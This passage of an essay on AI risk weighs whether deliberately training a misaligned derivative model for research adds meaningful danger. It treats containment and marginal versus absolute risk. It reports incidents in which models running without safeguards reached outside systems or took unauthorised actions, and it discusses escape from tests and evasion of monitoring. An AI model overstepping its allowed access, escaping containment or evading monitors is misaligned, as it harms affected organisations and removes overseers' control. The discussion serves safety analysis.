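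Deliberately training a model to be misaligned would also make the scenario more likely. Redwood Research thinks current models are still quite unlikely to develop an ambitious secret goal, but a team that trains a derivative to have one has created that misalignment itself. It should therefore keep the derivative away from code, memory and servers that other models use. Otherwise a fairly weak derivative might influence a stronger model, and the derivative's own capabilities would no longer limit the harm.

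### Whether one more dangerous model matters

The best reply to these worries is that the laboratory already has an equally capable helpful-only model, which will assist with an attack if asked. A thief who copied that model would have no use for the misaligned derivative, which might pursue its own aims instead of the thief's. One more derivative therefore adds very little risk of theft or misuse.

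Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic estimating both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given that other companies' models exist. The same distinction applies within one laboratory. The absolute risk from a misaligned derivative of Astra could be high even if the marginal risk from building it was low.

The derivative would also get far less use than a working model. In the invented example, the expected number of harmful events was 0.5 over 10,000 sessions with the derivative. If researchers ran it for only 100 sessions, the expected number would be 0.005, the same as for the helpful-only model in ordinary use. Better isolation would reduce that number further. The laboratory might also learn from the experiment how to catch a model that became misaligned by accident.

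This argument is strong when containment works, but models running without some of their safeguards have already reached systems they should not have touched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the earliest case, from January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a fifth incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

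These incidents support part of the reply, since they confirm that testers routinely run dangerous models with reduced protection. They also show that such models can get out of a test through a mistake and that months may pass before anyone notices. A model that wanted to get out would probably take more advantage of the same mistake.

Anthropic's August report claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, which finds the argument unsatisfying, Anthropic reasons that a saboteur would struggle to evade its monitoring and would seldom have a motive to try. Neither reason applies to researchers who build a misaligned model openly, with permission and for good purposes. For their work, a low marginal risk depends on isolating the model well and running it little.
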